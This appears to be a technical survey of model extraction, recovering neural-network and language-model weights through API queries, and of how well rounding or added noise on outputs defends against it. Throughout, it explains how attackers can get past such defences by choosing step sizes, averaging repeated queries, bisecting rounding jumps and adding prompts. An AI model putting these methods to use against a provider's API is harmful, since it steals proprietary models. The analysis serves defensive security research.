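# Recovering a model's parameters from noisy outputs, and whether rounding or perturbing the answers prevents it

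## What is recovered, and where the noise comes from

Model extraction is the reconstruction of all or part of a machine-learning model from its answers to chosen questions. Typically, a company trains a model at great expense, keeps the numbers inside it secret, and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which takes an input from a customer's program and sends back an output. Anyone who collects enough of these input-output pairs can try to work out the secret numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent under 20 dollars on queries to compute the whole last layer of two commercial OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, apart from an ambiguity that no query can resolve.

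Most recovery methods assume exact answers. Real answers are rounded, cut short or slightly random, and a provider could deliberately make them less exact. Whether this inexactness protects the model depends on its kind and on what the attacker wants, so interpreting the evidence requires defining both first.

### The model and the oracle

A model here is a function f_θ that turns an input x into an output f_θ(x). The parameters θ are the numbers that training has set. In a neural network, these are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer of units ("neurons") to the next, and biases, which are constants that the neurons add. Most of the theory covers ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

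A classifier or a language model ends in a list of raw scores, one for each possible output. These scores are the logits. For a language model the possible outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), and there are tens of thousands of them. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

APIs that reveal numbers at all usually return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the p_i.

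Researchers call whatever answers the learner's queries an oracle, and describe it by what it returns and how accurately. The most informative oracles exist mainly in theory. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) assumes complete outputs, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines an exact logit oracle and an ε-approximate one, which returns every logit to within ε of its true value once the average logit has been subtracted.

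Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API in 2024 that returned full logits. Some returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to push chosen tokens into that group. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues queried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to dozens of providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, but only for the top 5, 8 or 20 tokens. The rest returned only text. Text is normally sampled at random from the model's probabilities, so it gives a noisy view of them even when the interface works perfectly.

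### Two different prizes

Parameter recovery means reconstructing some or all of a model's weights, up to changes that leave its function the same. A functional copy is a second model that gives nearly the same answers but may have different weights.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) makes finer distinctions among the goals of extraction. The strictest realistic goal is functional equivalence, which means the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Fidelity requires agreement only on inputs of a given kind, including those the original gets wrong. Task accuracy requires only that the copy do the task as well as the original, so it may make different mistakes. Carlini and colleagues added a graded version of functional equivalence in 2020. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent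 on a set S if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs in S. Their attack on a network of about 100,000 parameters matched the original to within 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, on all inputs.

Trained copies come nowhere near such figures. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original on only 93.4% of inputs. The paper attributes the disagreement to randomness in the training of both models, so some of a copy's error does not come from the interface.

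Noise such as rounding might prevent parameter recovery but barely affect the training of a copy. Parameter recovery compares the model's answers to nearly identical questions, so it depends on the last digits of those answers. A copy can be trained on labels alone, as in several attacks in the survey by Jagielski and colleagues.

### Changes that no query can detect

Nobody can recover a network's weights exactly as the provider stores them, even with perfect answers, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron computes 3x + 6 and the next layer multiplies its output by 2. The neuron then contributes 6x + 12 when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Halving the neuron's own numbers to get 1.5x + 3 and doubling the outgoing weight to 4 leaves that contribution unchanged. The same is true for scaling by any positive factor, as long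 as the outgoing weight is divided by it. A negative factor would switch the neuron on where it used to be off, so a recovery method has to get each neuron's sign right. Reordering the neurons within a layer or adding one that never contributes to the output also leaves the function unchanged.

The last layer of a language model has a larger freedom of this sort. It multiplies a hidden vector g, of length h, by a matrix W to produce the logits. For any invertible h × h matrix G, the product (W·G)·(G⁻¹·g) equals W·g, so someone who sees only logits can find W up to a change of basis. In a LLaMA model with h = 4,096 and 32,000 tokens, W has about 131 million entries, and G has nearly 17 million unknown entries. Carlini and colleagues show that the transformer architecture, which is standard for language models, in principle narrows the ambiguity to rotations and reflections, but they have no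 efficient algorithm for narrowing it that far. Softmax adds a small freedom, because raising every logit by the same constant leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Recovery also finds only the parts of a model that its function uses. The same attack returned a hidden size of 757 for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a nominal hidden size of 768. The team then checked the weights and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

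None of these ambiguities counts as an error below. A recovered matrix is accurate if some permitted change brings it close to the real one.

### Model error and interface error

Suppose a learner believes that a model has the form f(x) = ax + b and wants to find a and b. Two queries are enough. The slope a is the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the inputs. We can compare three ways this can go wrong, using 0.37x + 1.20 as the trained model.

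| | Exact line | Slight curve (0.01x² added) | Slope stored as 0.35 | Answers rounded to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at x = 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| Answer at x = 1 | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.6 |
| Answer at x = 10 | 4.90 | 5.90 | 4.70 | 4.9 |
| Slope from x = 0 and 1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Slope from x = 0 and 10 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The curve is a model error, meaning that the real model doesn't have the mathematical form the recovery algorithm assumes. Every answer is correct, and repeating a query returns the same answer. With many queries, the learner ends up with the best-fitting line, which depends on the points it queried.

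When a provider quantizes a model, it stores the weights at low precision to save memory, so a slope of 0.37 might be stored as 0.35. The result is still a line, so the assumed form is right, but this counts as model error because the change is in the function itself and affects every answer consistently. The learner recovers 0.35 perfectly and can't recover 0.37 with any number of queries. Since 0.35 is the model that customers are paying for, a thief may be content with it. Quantization could even help the thief. Carlini and colleagues point out that only one choice of the unknown G should make every entry of W a value that the low-precision format can store, although finding that choice is computationally hard in general.

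Rounding is an interface error, a gap between what the model computed and what the API returned. In the table, spreading the queries from 1 apart to 10 apart reduces the slope error from rounding to at most 0.01, but increases the error from the curve from 0.01 to 0.10. A learner facing both errors has to compromise on the spacing.

The curve also illustrates why model error needs more care when the learner chooses the questions, a setting that Golowich and colleagues compare with learning from random samples. If a model is extremely close to the assumed form on typical inputs, a modest number of random samples will almost never reveal the difference, so an algorithm designed for the ideal form still works. An algorithm that picks its own queries may choose inputs that never occur in ordinary use, where the real model can be far from the assumed form. Golowich and colleagues assume approximate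 low logit rank, which means that a language model's table of logits is close to a matrix of low rank. This assumption holds only on average over typical text, so they had to design an algorithm that stays near typical text.

### Kinds of interface error

Rounding changes a value by at most s/2, where the rounding step s is the spacing between the values the interface can return. This hard limit makes rounding the easiest kind of noise to analyse.

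Fresh noise is random error drawn anew for each query, even when the learner repeats a query. Averaging reduces it. If the error averages zero with a typical size of 0.1, the mean of 100 repetitions is off by about 0.01. Repeatable noise is the same each time the same query arrives. A provider could produce it by feeding the query and a secret key into a pseudorandom generator. Repeating a query then gives no new information, so the learner has to query neighbouring inputs, whose errors may cancel. An oracle with repeatable noise is just a different, more jagged function, and the error counts as noise only because the learner is trying to recover the smoother function underneath.

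A provider can also make changes that mislead an attacker, whereas random noise only makes the attacker's estimates less precise. Carlini and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small by appending columns of small weights to the last layer and feeding random numbers into them. Their own attack then estimated the model's width as 1,024 dimensions, though the model's predictions barely changed.

Some values are also withheld, such as those for all tokens below the top five, or all the numbers behind a label. Withholding a value rarely hides everything about it. For example, if a token is missing from a top-20 list, its log-probability can't exceed the smallest one on the list, and Chauvin and colleagues use that smallest value for missing tokens.

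### Noise that nobody added

A model's outputs are slightly inexact even when the provider doesn't deliberately perturb them. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces small shifts in logits to this effect.

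The order varies because servers batch many customers' requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size determines how the hardware splits up long sums. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that names the changing load on the server as the main reason the same prompt gets different answers.

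Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran the same prompts 50 times on each of four open models, in batches with varying numbers of other prompts, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The probabilities varied more in larger batches. The make of processor and the choice of model made little difference.

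The 90% figure makes the interface look less noisy than it is for a learner trying to recover weights. Most of the recorded probabilities were close to zero, where softmax shrinks the effect of changes in the logits. With two tokens, a shift of 0.1 in one logit takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.525, but a probability of 0.010 only to about 0.011. Fu and colleagues found that the logits themselves vary about equally at all probabilities. Weight recovery uses logits or log-probabilities, so unlikely tokens are no less noisy for this purpose than tokens with middling probabilities. The experiments used single processors and one 16-bit number format, and larger deployments may well be noisier.

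In commercial services, this variation behaves mostly like noise drawn anew for each query. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and found that each token's log-probability varied around a steady average. In tests on open models, averaging ten answers was often enough to detect a change as small as one step of further training. Averaging gives the learner the mean of the values the server computes, which may differ from the value exact arithmetic would give.

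*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking providers' computations, notes that "batch-invariant" software produces identical results as long as the model, the program and the type of processor stay fixed. Real services often mix processors and programs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions that the same open model performs differently from one provider to another, which is consistent with differences in prompt templates, quantization and serving software. Some of these differences cause model error and others cause interface error, and an outsider often can't tell which kind explains a given discrepancy. Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 probable changes across 189 commercial endpoints, but their method could not distinguish a new model from new hardware.

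### What the evidence has to settle

The accuracy of recovery from noisy outputs may be measured by the error in the weights, after the best permitted change of basis or scale, or by the error in the outputs. A small error in one doesn't guarantee a small error in the other.

When the noise is drawn afresh for each query, halving the error by averaging takes four times as many queries. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from 20 dollars to 2,000 dollars is useful, but it doesn't make the attack impossible. The cost also depends on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and adjust their method to it.

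These defenses can also hurt honest users. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise on the logits would stop their attack but could also make the model less useful. Removing logit bias would hurt customers who rely on it to steer a model's output. Withholding log-probabilities would take away a way to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model. Chauvin and colleagues used them to do this for about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

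## How an error in the outputs becomes an error in the parameters

Recovery methods usually calculate a model's weights from measured slopes, curvatures or large tables of outputs. Each step of the calculation can shrink or magnify an output error, so the size of the resulting error in the weights depends as much on where the learner places the queries as on how inexact the answers are.

### Slopes

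Suppose that along some line through the input space the model's output is f(x) = ax + b. A learner queries two points, each at distance h from a point x₀, and estimates the slope as

a ≈ [f(x₀ + h) − f(x₀ − h)] / (2h)

If the interface rounds with step s, each answer is off by at most s/2 and the difference between two answers by at most s, so the slope estimated from queries 2h apart is off by at most s/(2h). With s = 0.001, the error can reach 0.05 when h = 0.01, but only 0.0005 when h = 1. If the rounding is 100 times coarser, the error bound stays the same as long as the learner can place the queries 100 times further apart.

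The 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov takes tiny steps. According to Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, it relies on output differences of about 10⁻¹¹ or less, which rounding erases even when it is too fine for a customer to notice. Their own attack instead takes the widest steps it can.

Each neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off at a border in the input space. These borders divide the space into regions, and the network is exactly linear inside each one. This limits how wide the steps can be, because the points used to measure a slope must lie in the same region. The slope changes abruptly at a border. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient (the list of slopes in all input directions) changes there by v·w, where w is the list of the neuron's incoming weights and v is its outgoing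 weight. A learner can therefore recover the incoming weights, up to scale and sign, by measuring the gradient on both sides and subtracting. Each slope is off by up to s/(2h), so each entry of the difference is off by up to s/h.

Both queries have to lie in the same region. If the region has width r along the line, h can't exceed r/2, so the bound on the error can't fall below s/r. When s = 0.001, a region 0.02 wide leaves an error of up to 0.05. Counting rounding steps is often more useful. The output rises by a·r across the region, so the relative error in the slope is at most s/(a·r), which is one divided by the number of steps the output climbs. Noman and colleagues aim for 64 steps, which limits the relative error to about 1.6%. If the output climbs less than one step, both answers may be identical, in which case the learner finds out only that the slope is smaller than s/r.

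The learner doesn't know in advance where the borders are, but a third query at the midpoint helps to detect them. On a straight line, the middle answer is the average of the outer two. If one border lies inside the window, the middle answer differs from that average by exactly h times the error that the border causes in the slope. If rounding hides this difference, the slope error from the border is therefore only about s/h. The test can fail when two borders lie on opposite sides of the midpoint and their effects on the difference cancel.

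### Curvature

Many transformers use smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, whose slope changes gradually everywhere instead of jumping at sharp borders. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) extract weights from the second derivatives instead. For the two-layer blocks they study, the matrix of second derivatives is a weighted sum of terms w·wᵀ, one for each neuron's weight vector w, so several of these matrices can reveal the direction of every w. Their method feeds arbitrary vectors directly into one block inside the model, which is far more access than an ordinary API allows.

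The standard estimate of a second derivative takes three queries:

f″(x) ≈ [f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)] / h²

If each answer is off by at most d, the numerator, f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h), is off by at most d + 2d + d = 4d, and the estimate by at most 4d/h². The formula itself adds a second error, called model error, which is zero if the curvature changes linearly. Expanding f(x + h) and f(x − h) in powers of h shows that this error is at most Mh²/12, where M is the largest absolute value of the fourth derivative between x − h and x + h.

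Shrinking the step magnifies the output error but reduces the leftover. The table uses M = 1 and d = 0.0005, which corresponds to rounding with s = 0.001.

| h | From the outputs, 4d/h² | From the formula, Mh²/12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.00001 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.2 |
| 0.39 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.083 | 0.085 |

The two contributions to the error, 4d/h² and Mh²/12, have the product Md/3 for any step h. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best step satisfies 4d/h² = Mh²/12, which gives h = (48d/M)^(1/4). The total error is then 2√(Md/3).

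If the learner adjusts the step, the error in the curvature grows only with the square root of the output error, so rounding is a weaker defence than it looks. Rounding to 0.1 instead of 0.001 increases the output error a hundredfold but the curvature error only tenfold, from 0.026 to 0.26. A learner who keeps the step that suited exact answers gets a much larger error. Hasan and Vassilev saw both outcomes in their experiments.

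The learner can reduce the error further by adding queries at x ± 2h, which gives a five-point formula. Its leftover error depends on the sixth derivative and shrinks like h⁴. If the sixth derivative is also at most 1, the best h in the example is about 0.70 and the total error is about 0.008, less than a third of the three-point figure. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, give a general formula for the best step, which implies that the error scales as d^(2/3) for five points, compared with d^(1/2) for three. However, the function has to stay smooth over a wider range, because the outermost queries are now 1.4 away from x instead of 0.39.

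An attacker won't know M beforehand. Shi and colleagues avoid estimating it by searching for h directly. They compute a combination of answers that would be zero if the answers lay on a straight line, and compare its size with the known noise level. h is too small if the noise dominates the combination, and too large if the combination is many times larger than the noise. The search stops between these two conditions, with an h within a small constant factor of the best one. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) treats random noise similarly, choosing the step from the noise's standard deviation and an estimate of the curvature.

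### Repeating a query

Averaging repeated answers to the same query reduces noise that is drawn afresh each time, but not rounding error, which is the same each time. If n independent errors each have standard deviation σ, their variances add, so their sum has standard deviation σ√n and their mean has standard deviation σ/√n. Reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore requires sending every query 100² = 10,000 times.

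For a slope inside a linear region, the parameter error falls at the same rate as the output error, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The error in a curvature estimate scales as the square root of the output error if the estimate uses the three-point formula with the best step size. It therefore falls only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of queries, and halving it takes 16 times as many.

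Repeating a query doesn't reduce the error if the outputs are only rounded. With a rounding step of s = 0.1, an output of 1.57 comes back as 1.6 every time. Varying the inputs can help. If the outputs range over many rounding steps, the rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −s/2 and s/2, with a standard deviation of s/√12, or about 0.29s. They then largely cancel when the learner fits a line through many points. Repeatable noise cancels in the same way if its values at neighbouring inputs are unrelated. Varying the inputs doesn't help if the errors at neighbouring inputs are alike, as they are when the output changes by less than one rounding step across the region.

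Adding noise before rounding can undo the protection that rounding provides. Suppose the true output is 1.57, and for each answer the provider adds fresh noise, spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, then rounds to the nearest 0.1. About 30% of the answers are 1.5 and 70% are 1.6. Their average is 1.57, which reveals the digit that rounding alone would have hidden. If the provider rounds first and then adds the noise, the average is 1.6 and the digit stays hidden.

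### What a rounding jump reveals

Rounding hides the last digits of the output at most inputs, but they can be recovered at the inputs where the rounded answer changes. With s = 0.1, the answer changes from 1.2 to 1.3 exactly where the true output is 1.25. Noman and colleagues note that a rounded output jumps where the true output crosses (k + ½)s for a whole number k, although their own estimate counts the jumps across a wide window rather than searching for each one.

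A learner who can choose any real number as input can use bisection to find where the rounded answer jumps. Take the line 0.37x + 1.20 from the previous section, where rounded answers at x = 0 and x = 1 gave a slope of 0.40. To find the jump from 1.2 to 1.3, the learner queries x = 0.5, checks whether the rounded answer is still 1.2, keeps the half of the interval that contains the jump, and repeats. Thirty queries locate the jump to within about 10⁻⁹, at x = 0.135135..., and thirty more locate the jump from 1.3 to 1.4 at x = 0.405405.... The unrounded output rises by exactly 0.1 between the two jumps, so the slope is 0.1/0.270270... = 0.37, correct to a few billionths.

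The floor of s/r for two rounded answers therefore doesn't apply to a learner who locates jumps, but the region must still contain two of them. When the input has several dimensions, even one jump is useful, because the inputs where it occurs form a flat surface inside the region. The tilt of that surface gives the ratios between the slopes, but not their overall size.

Fresh noise blurs the jump because the answer near it varies from one query to the next. The learner then has to estimate where the two answers become equally common, which again means averaging over repeated queries. The interface also has to accept inputs with enough digits to locate the jump.

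Language models take tokens as input, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Replacing one with the other changes the logits by an amount that the learner can't make arbitrarily small, so the learner can't use bisection to find a rounding boundary. Some prompt may well have a logit very close to a boundary, but the learner can't tell which one from the rounded answers. An API that accepts a logit bias makes bisection possible to a limited extent, because the learner can vary the bias in small amounts.

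### Conditioning

The learner usually measures a mixture of several weights and has to solve equations to separate them. Suppose the learner measures p + q and p − q, where p and q are unknown weights, and each measurement is off by at most 0.0005. Half the difference between the measurements gives q to within 0.0005. If the learner measures p + q and p + 1.1q instead, with the same measurement error, q is the difference divided by 0.1, and its error can reach 0.01, which is twenty times as large. Mathematicians use the term conditioning for how much a problem magnifies errors in its inputs.

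The singular values of the matrix that turns the weights (p, q) into the two measurements show how much a measurement error can grow when we solve for the weights. A matrix turns a unit sphere into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Both are 1.41 for the first pair of equations, and they are 2.05 and 0.049 for the second. Solving the equations undoes the stretching, so it divides an error by the singular value for its direction. The worst case therefore depends on the smallest singular value, and for the second pair the error can grow by a factor of about 20 (1/0.049).

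The same holds when Hasan and Vassilev solve for neuron directions. They prove that, for small errors, the error in the recovered directions is at most of the order of η/κ, where η is the total error in the second-derivative matrices and κ is the smallest singular value of the equations linking directions to matrices. For three trained GELU models, κ averaged 0.027 when the learner used 8 matrices and 0.104 when it used 16. Doubling the number of equally noisy matrices raises η by a factor of about 1.4, so the bound on the error falls by a factor of about 2.8. The additional matrices require no new queries, because the learner computes them from other combinations of the outputs it already has. A provider who chose a noise level to defeat the 8-matrix version would therefore have overestimated the protection.

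### Tables of outputs

Recovering the last layer of a language model starts with a table of logits, with one row per prompt and one column per token. We assume for now that the interface returns every logit. Each row is the last-layer matrix W applied to a hidden vector of length h, so the exact table has at most h nonzero singular values. Counting them gives the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues did this for commercial models. The corresponding h singular vectors in token space span the same space as the columns of W, which determines W up to a change of basis.

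Noise turns the exact table A into A + E. Two classical theorems limit the damage in terms of ‖E‖, the norm of the noise, which is the largest singular value of E. Weyl's inequality deals with the singular values σ₁, σ₂, ... in descending order:

|σᵢ(A + E) − σᵢ(A)| ≤ ‖E‖

No singular value moves by more than the norm of the noise, but the directions are less stable. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a small example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 1.001 and 0.999 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing every entry by 0.001 can produce a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.001 elsewhere. Its singular values are still 1.001 and 0.999, but its directions have turned by 45 degrees. Such tiny noise can turn them this far because the effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the gap between the two singular values, which is also tiny.

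Wedin's bound makes this precise. Let g be the gap between the r-th and the next singular value of the true table, and let θ be the largest angle between the true space of the top r directions and the estimated one. If ‖E‖ < g, then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (g − ‖E‖)

To use either theorem, the learner needs to know ‖E‖. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) sets out the law that ‖E‖ is close to σ(√m + √n) for an m × n matrix of independent errors with standard deviation σ. *Gordon's inequality and condition numbers in conic optimization* (2014) states that the expected norm is at most this value when the errors are normally distributed.

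With 5,000 prompts, 50,000 tokens and noise of 0.01, the norm of the noise is about 0.01 × (70.7 + 223.6) = 2.9. Suppose the smallest true singular value is 10. By Weyl's inequality, every true direction still has a singular value of at least 7.1 in the noisy table, and the noise alone produces none above 2.9, so the learner can easily count the true ones. Wedin's bound with g = 10 gives sin θ ≤ 2.9/7.1 = 0.42, so the worst direction is off by at most about 25 degrees, which is a loose guarantee for the weights.

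With noise of 0.1, ‖E‖ is 29. The noise may now hide a true singular value of 10, and Wedin's bound doesn't apply because ‖E‖ exceeds the gap. By Weyl's inequality, directions with true singular values above about 59 can still be distinguished from the noise. This kind of defence therefore hides the weakest directions of the last layer first.

Model error loosens Wedin's bound by narrowing the gap g. If the true table isn't exactly rank r and its next singular value is 4 rather than 0, g falls to 6. With the smaller noise, the bound rises from 0.42 to 0.96, which is almost no guarantee. Averaging can reduce ‖E‖ but can't widen the gap.

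These theorems cover the worst case, and random noise often causes less error than they allow. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, simulated a 400 × 400 matrix of rank 2 with a top singular value of 200 and a gap of 8, adding random noise of +1 or −1 to every entry. The noise norm was about 40, so the classical bound gave no information, yet the sine of the angle between the true and estimated top directions was at most 0.2 with high probability. *Matrices with Gaussian noise* (2018) explains that this happens because the main directions of random noise are nearly at right angles to those of the signal, whereas the classical argument allows them to line up. The improvement is mainly in telling one true direction from another. For recovering the whole space of true directions, which is equivalent to recovering W up to a change of basis, the sharper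 bound in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) is essentially the same as Wedin's.

The norm of 2.9 depends on the errors being independent. An error of exactly +0.01 in every entry has a norm of 158, because all the errors have the same sign. Rounding falls between these two cases. A rounding step of 0.035 produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and if they behave as though they were independent, the norm is again 2.9. The only guaranteed upper bound is about 277, which the norm would reach if every error were 0.0175 with the same sign.

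### Why more prompts help

Each new prompt adds a row to the table. If new prompts produce hidden vectors with a similar spread to the old ones, the true singular values grow at least as fast as √m, and they can grow much faster at first. For a matrix of independent random hidden vectors with h = 4,096, the smallest singular value is about √m − √h, which rises from 7 to 77 as the number of prompts goes from 5,000 to 20,000. Real hidden vectors are less evenly spread than random ones, but a learner with barely more prompts than hidden dimensions has a badly conditioned problem, and adding prompts helps a lot.

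The noise norm grows more slowly than √m because the √n term, from the 50,000 tokens, stays fixed. Wedin's bound understates the benefit of more prompts, since it covers directions among both prompts and tokens, and the learner needs only the token directions. Independent errors add about mσ² to the squared length of the data along any one direction in token space. This contribution is almost equal in all directions when m is large, so the true directions stand out. A direction with true singular value t has a measured length of about √(t² + mσ²). The table shows the effect for noise of 0.1, with t growing as √m.

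| Prompts | Weakest true singular value | Measured length in that direction | Largest singular value of the noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 12 | 29 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 24 | 37 |
| 500,000 | 100 | 122 | 93 |

At 500,000 prompts, even the weakest true direction is stronger than anything the noise can produce. If the noise is drawn fresh for each query, the learner could instead send the original 5,000 prompts 100 times each and average the answers. This also takes 500,000 queries, and it reduces the noise from 0.1 to 0.01, the level in the first example. If repeating a prompt returns the same noise, averaging doesn't help and the learner needs new prompts, which work as long as the errors on different prompts are independent.

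## Stability theorems for neural network weights

Two networks can give almost identical answers and have very different weights. Take two ReLU neurons that together compute

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + d·x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

where d is a small positive number. The inputs to the two neurons differ by d·x₂, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so f is within d|x₂| of zero everywhere. If d is one millionth, x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the interface rounds to 0.001, every answer is 0. A network with all its weights at zero would give the same answers, yet both neurons here have weights of ordinary size.

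Rescaling the neurons doesn't remove the discrepancy. The gradient of f jumps by (1, d) at the first neuron's border, and this jump is the neuron's outgoing weight times its vector of incoming weights. Since the first coordinate of the jump is 1, at least one of the two weights multiplied to produce it must be 1 or more in absolute value.

The zero network closely matches f's outputs, so only parameter recovery fails. A stability guarantee for weights must therefore exclude networks like this one. The theorems below differ mainly in which networks they exclude and which errors they allow.

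### How badly stability can fail

The missing property is called inverse stability. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?*, define it for a family of networks as follows. There must be constants s and α such that, for any weights Γ in the family and any function g that the family can compute, some weights Φ in the family compute g and satisfy

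‖Φ − Γ‖ ≤ s · ‖g − f_Γ‖^α

Here f_Γ is the function that Γ computes, and the left side is the largest difference between corresponding weights. Φ can be any weights in the family that compute g, so reordering the neurons doesn't count as an error.

If the right side measures the largest difference in outputs, no choice of s and α works for ReLU networks in general. Berner and colleagues give the example

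g_k(x) = k·ReLU(k·x₁) − k·ReLU(k·x₁ − x₂/k²)

For inputs between −1 and 1, the outputs of g_k stay within 1/k of zero. Its gradient jumps by k² at the border of the first neuron, so any two-neuron network that computes g_k has a weight of at least k. At k = 1,000, the outputs stay within 0.001 of zero, but some weight is at least 1,000.

The same problem affects deeper networks and activation functions other than ReLU. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks of fixed size* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves a similar result for networks of any depth with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. It holds for any activation function that isn't a straight line and has bounded slope, which includes all the common ones. For each such architecture, there is a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink to zero everywhere on a bounded region,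 while any weights that compute them must grow without limit. The proof constructs networks whose outputs stay close to zero but whose slopes get steeper and steeper, like a shallow ripple with a very short wavelength. Their weights must grow because the steepest slope of a network with L layers is at most a constant times the L-th power of its largest weight.

### Conditions that restore stability

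Steep slopes cause these failures, so Berner and colleagues compare gradients instead of outputs. They find that four kinds of failure remain for networks with one hidden layer and no biases.

Stability can fail when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are badly out of balance. A neuron with incoming weights (5, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0 always outputs zero. The function 0.001·ReLU(x₂) and its gradient are both very close to zero, but a single neuron can compute this function only if its incoming weights point along x₂, so the first incoming weight has to change from 5 to 0.

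Duplicate neurons cause a similar problem. Two neurons, each with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1, together compute 2·ReLU(x₁). Adding 0.001·ReLU(x₂) to this function without adding a neuron requires changing one neuron's incoming weight on x₁ from 1 to 0.

The other two failures come from opposite weight vectors. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, a pair of opposite neurons can add up to a linear function, and several linear functions can cancel. For example, pairs along (1, −½), (−1, −½) and (0, 1) give six neurons of ordinary size that together compute exactly zero. In the paper's last example, the weights of one network point the opposite way from those of another. The networks' gradients differ by only 3, but their weights differ by at least k, where k can be arbitrarily large.

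Three conditions exclude all four cases. Each neuron's outgoing weights must be as large as its incoming ones, no two neurons may have incoming weights in the same direction, and the last two incoming weights of every neuron must be positive, which rules out opposite vectors. If the gradients of two such networks differ by at most D, then the second network's function can be produced by weights within 4√D of the first network's weights. For example, a gradient difference of 0.0001 allows a weight difference of up to 0.04.

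The square root comes from balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. If a neuron changes the gradient by 0.0001, the product of these weights is 0.0001, so when they are equal, each is 0.01.

These conditions are less restrictive than they look. A network can be made to meet the first two, without changing its function, by rescaling neurons and merging duplicates. The third reduces the range of functions the network can represent, but adding two constant inputs (1 and −1) and one more neuron restores it.

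The more serious limitation for a learner with rounded answers is that D depends on gradients. Rounding limits the error in outputs, but the learner can infer little from this about gradients in regions too narrow to measure, like the thin wedge between the two borders in the opening example. Berner and colleagues can get stability from outputs alone only by restricting the weights very strongly. Their theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights, since it only compares two given networks.

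### Random noise on the answers

*Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff, 2018) gives an algorithm for recovering the weights when noise is added directly to the outputs. The network computes U·ReLU(V·x), where V holds the incoming weights of k hidden neurons and U the outgoing ones. The network must have at least k outputs, and both matrices must have rank k. The learner doesn't choose the inputs, which come from a Gaussian distribution. Some assumption about the inputs is necessary, because for arbitrary inputs the problem is NP-hard even with two hidden neurons and no noise.

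With exact answers, the algorithm recovers U and V exactly, up to the order and scale of the neurons. The theorem for noisy answers allows independent errors with mean zero, variance σ² and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian. The algorithm then recovers each matrix to within any chosen ε, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors in its entries. The number of samples and the running time are polynomial in 1/ε, σ, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the condition numbers of U and V (each matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest). Bakshi and colleagues prove that these requirements must grow at least linearly with the condition number of V.

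Such noise therefore increases the work needed for recovery but doesn't prevent it. However, the theorem doesn't specify the polynomial, so a provider can't use it to determine whether a given σ multiplies that work by ten or by a billion.

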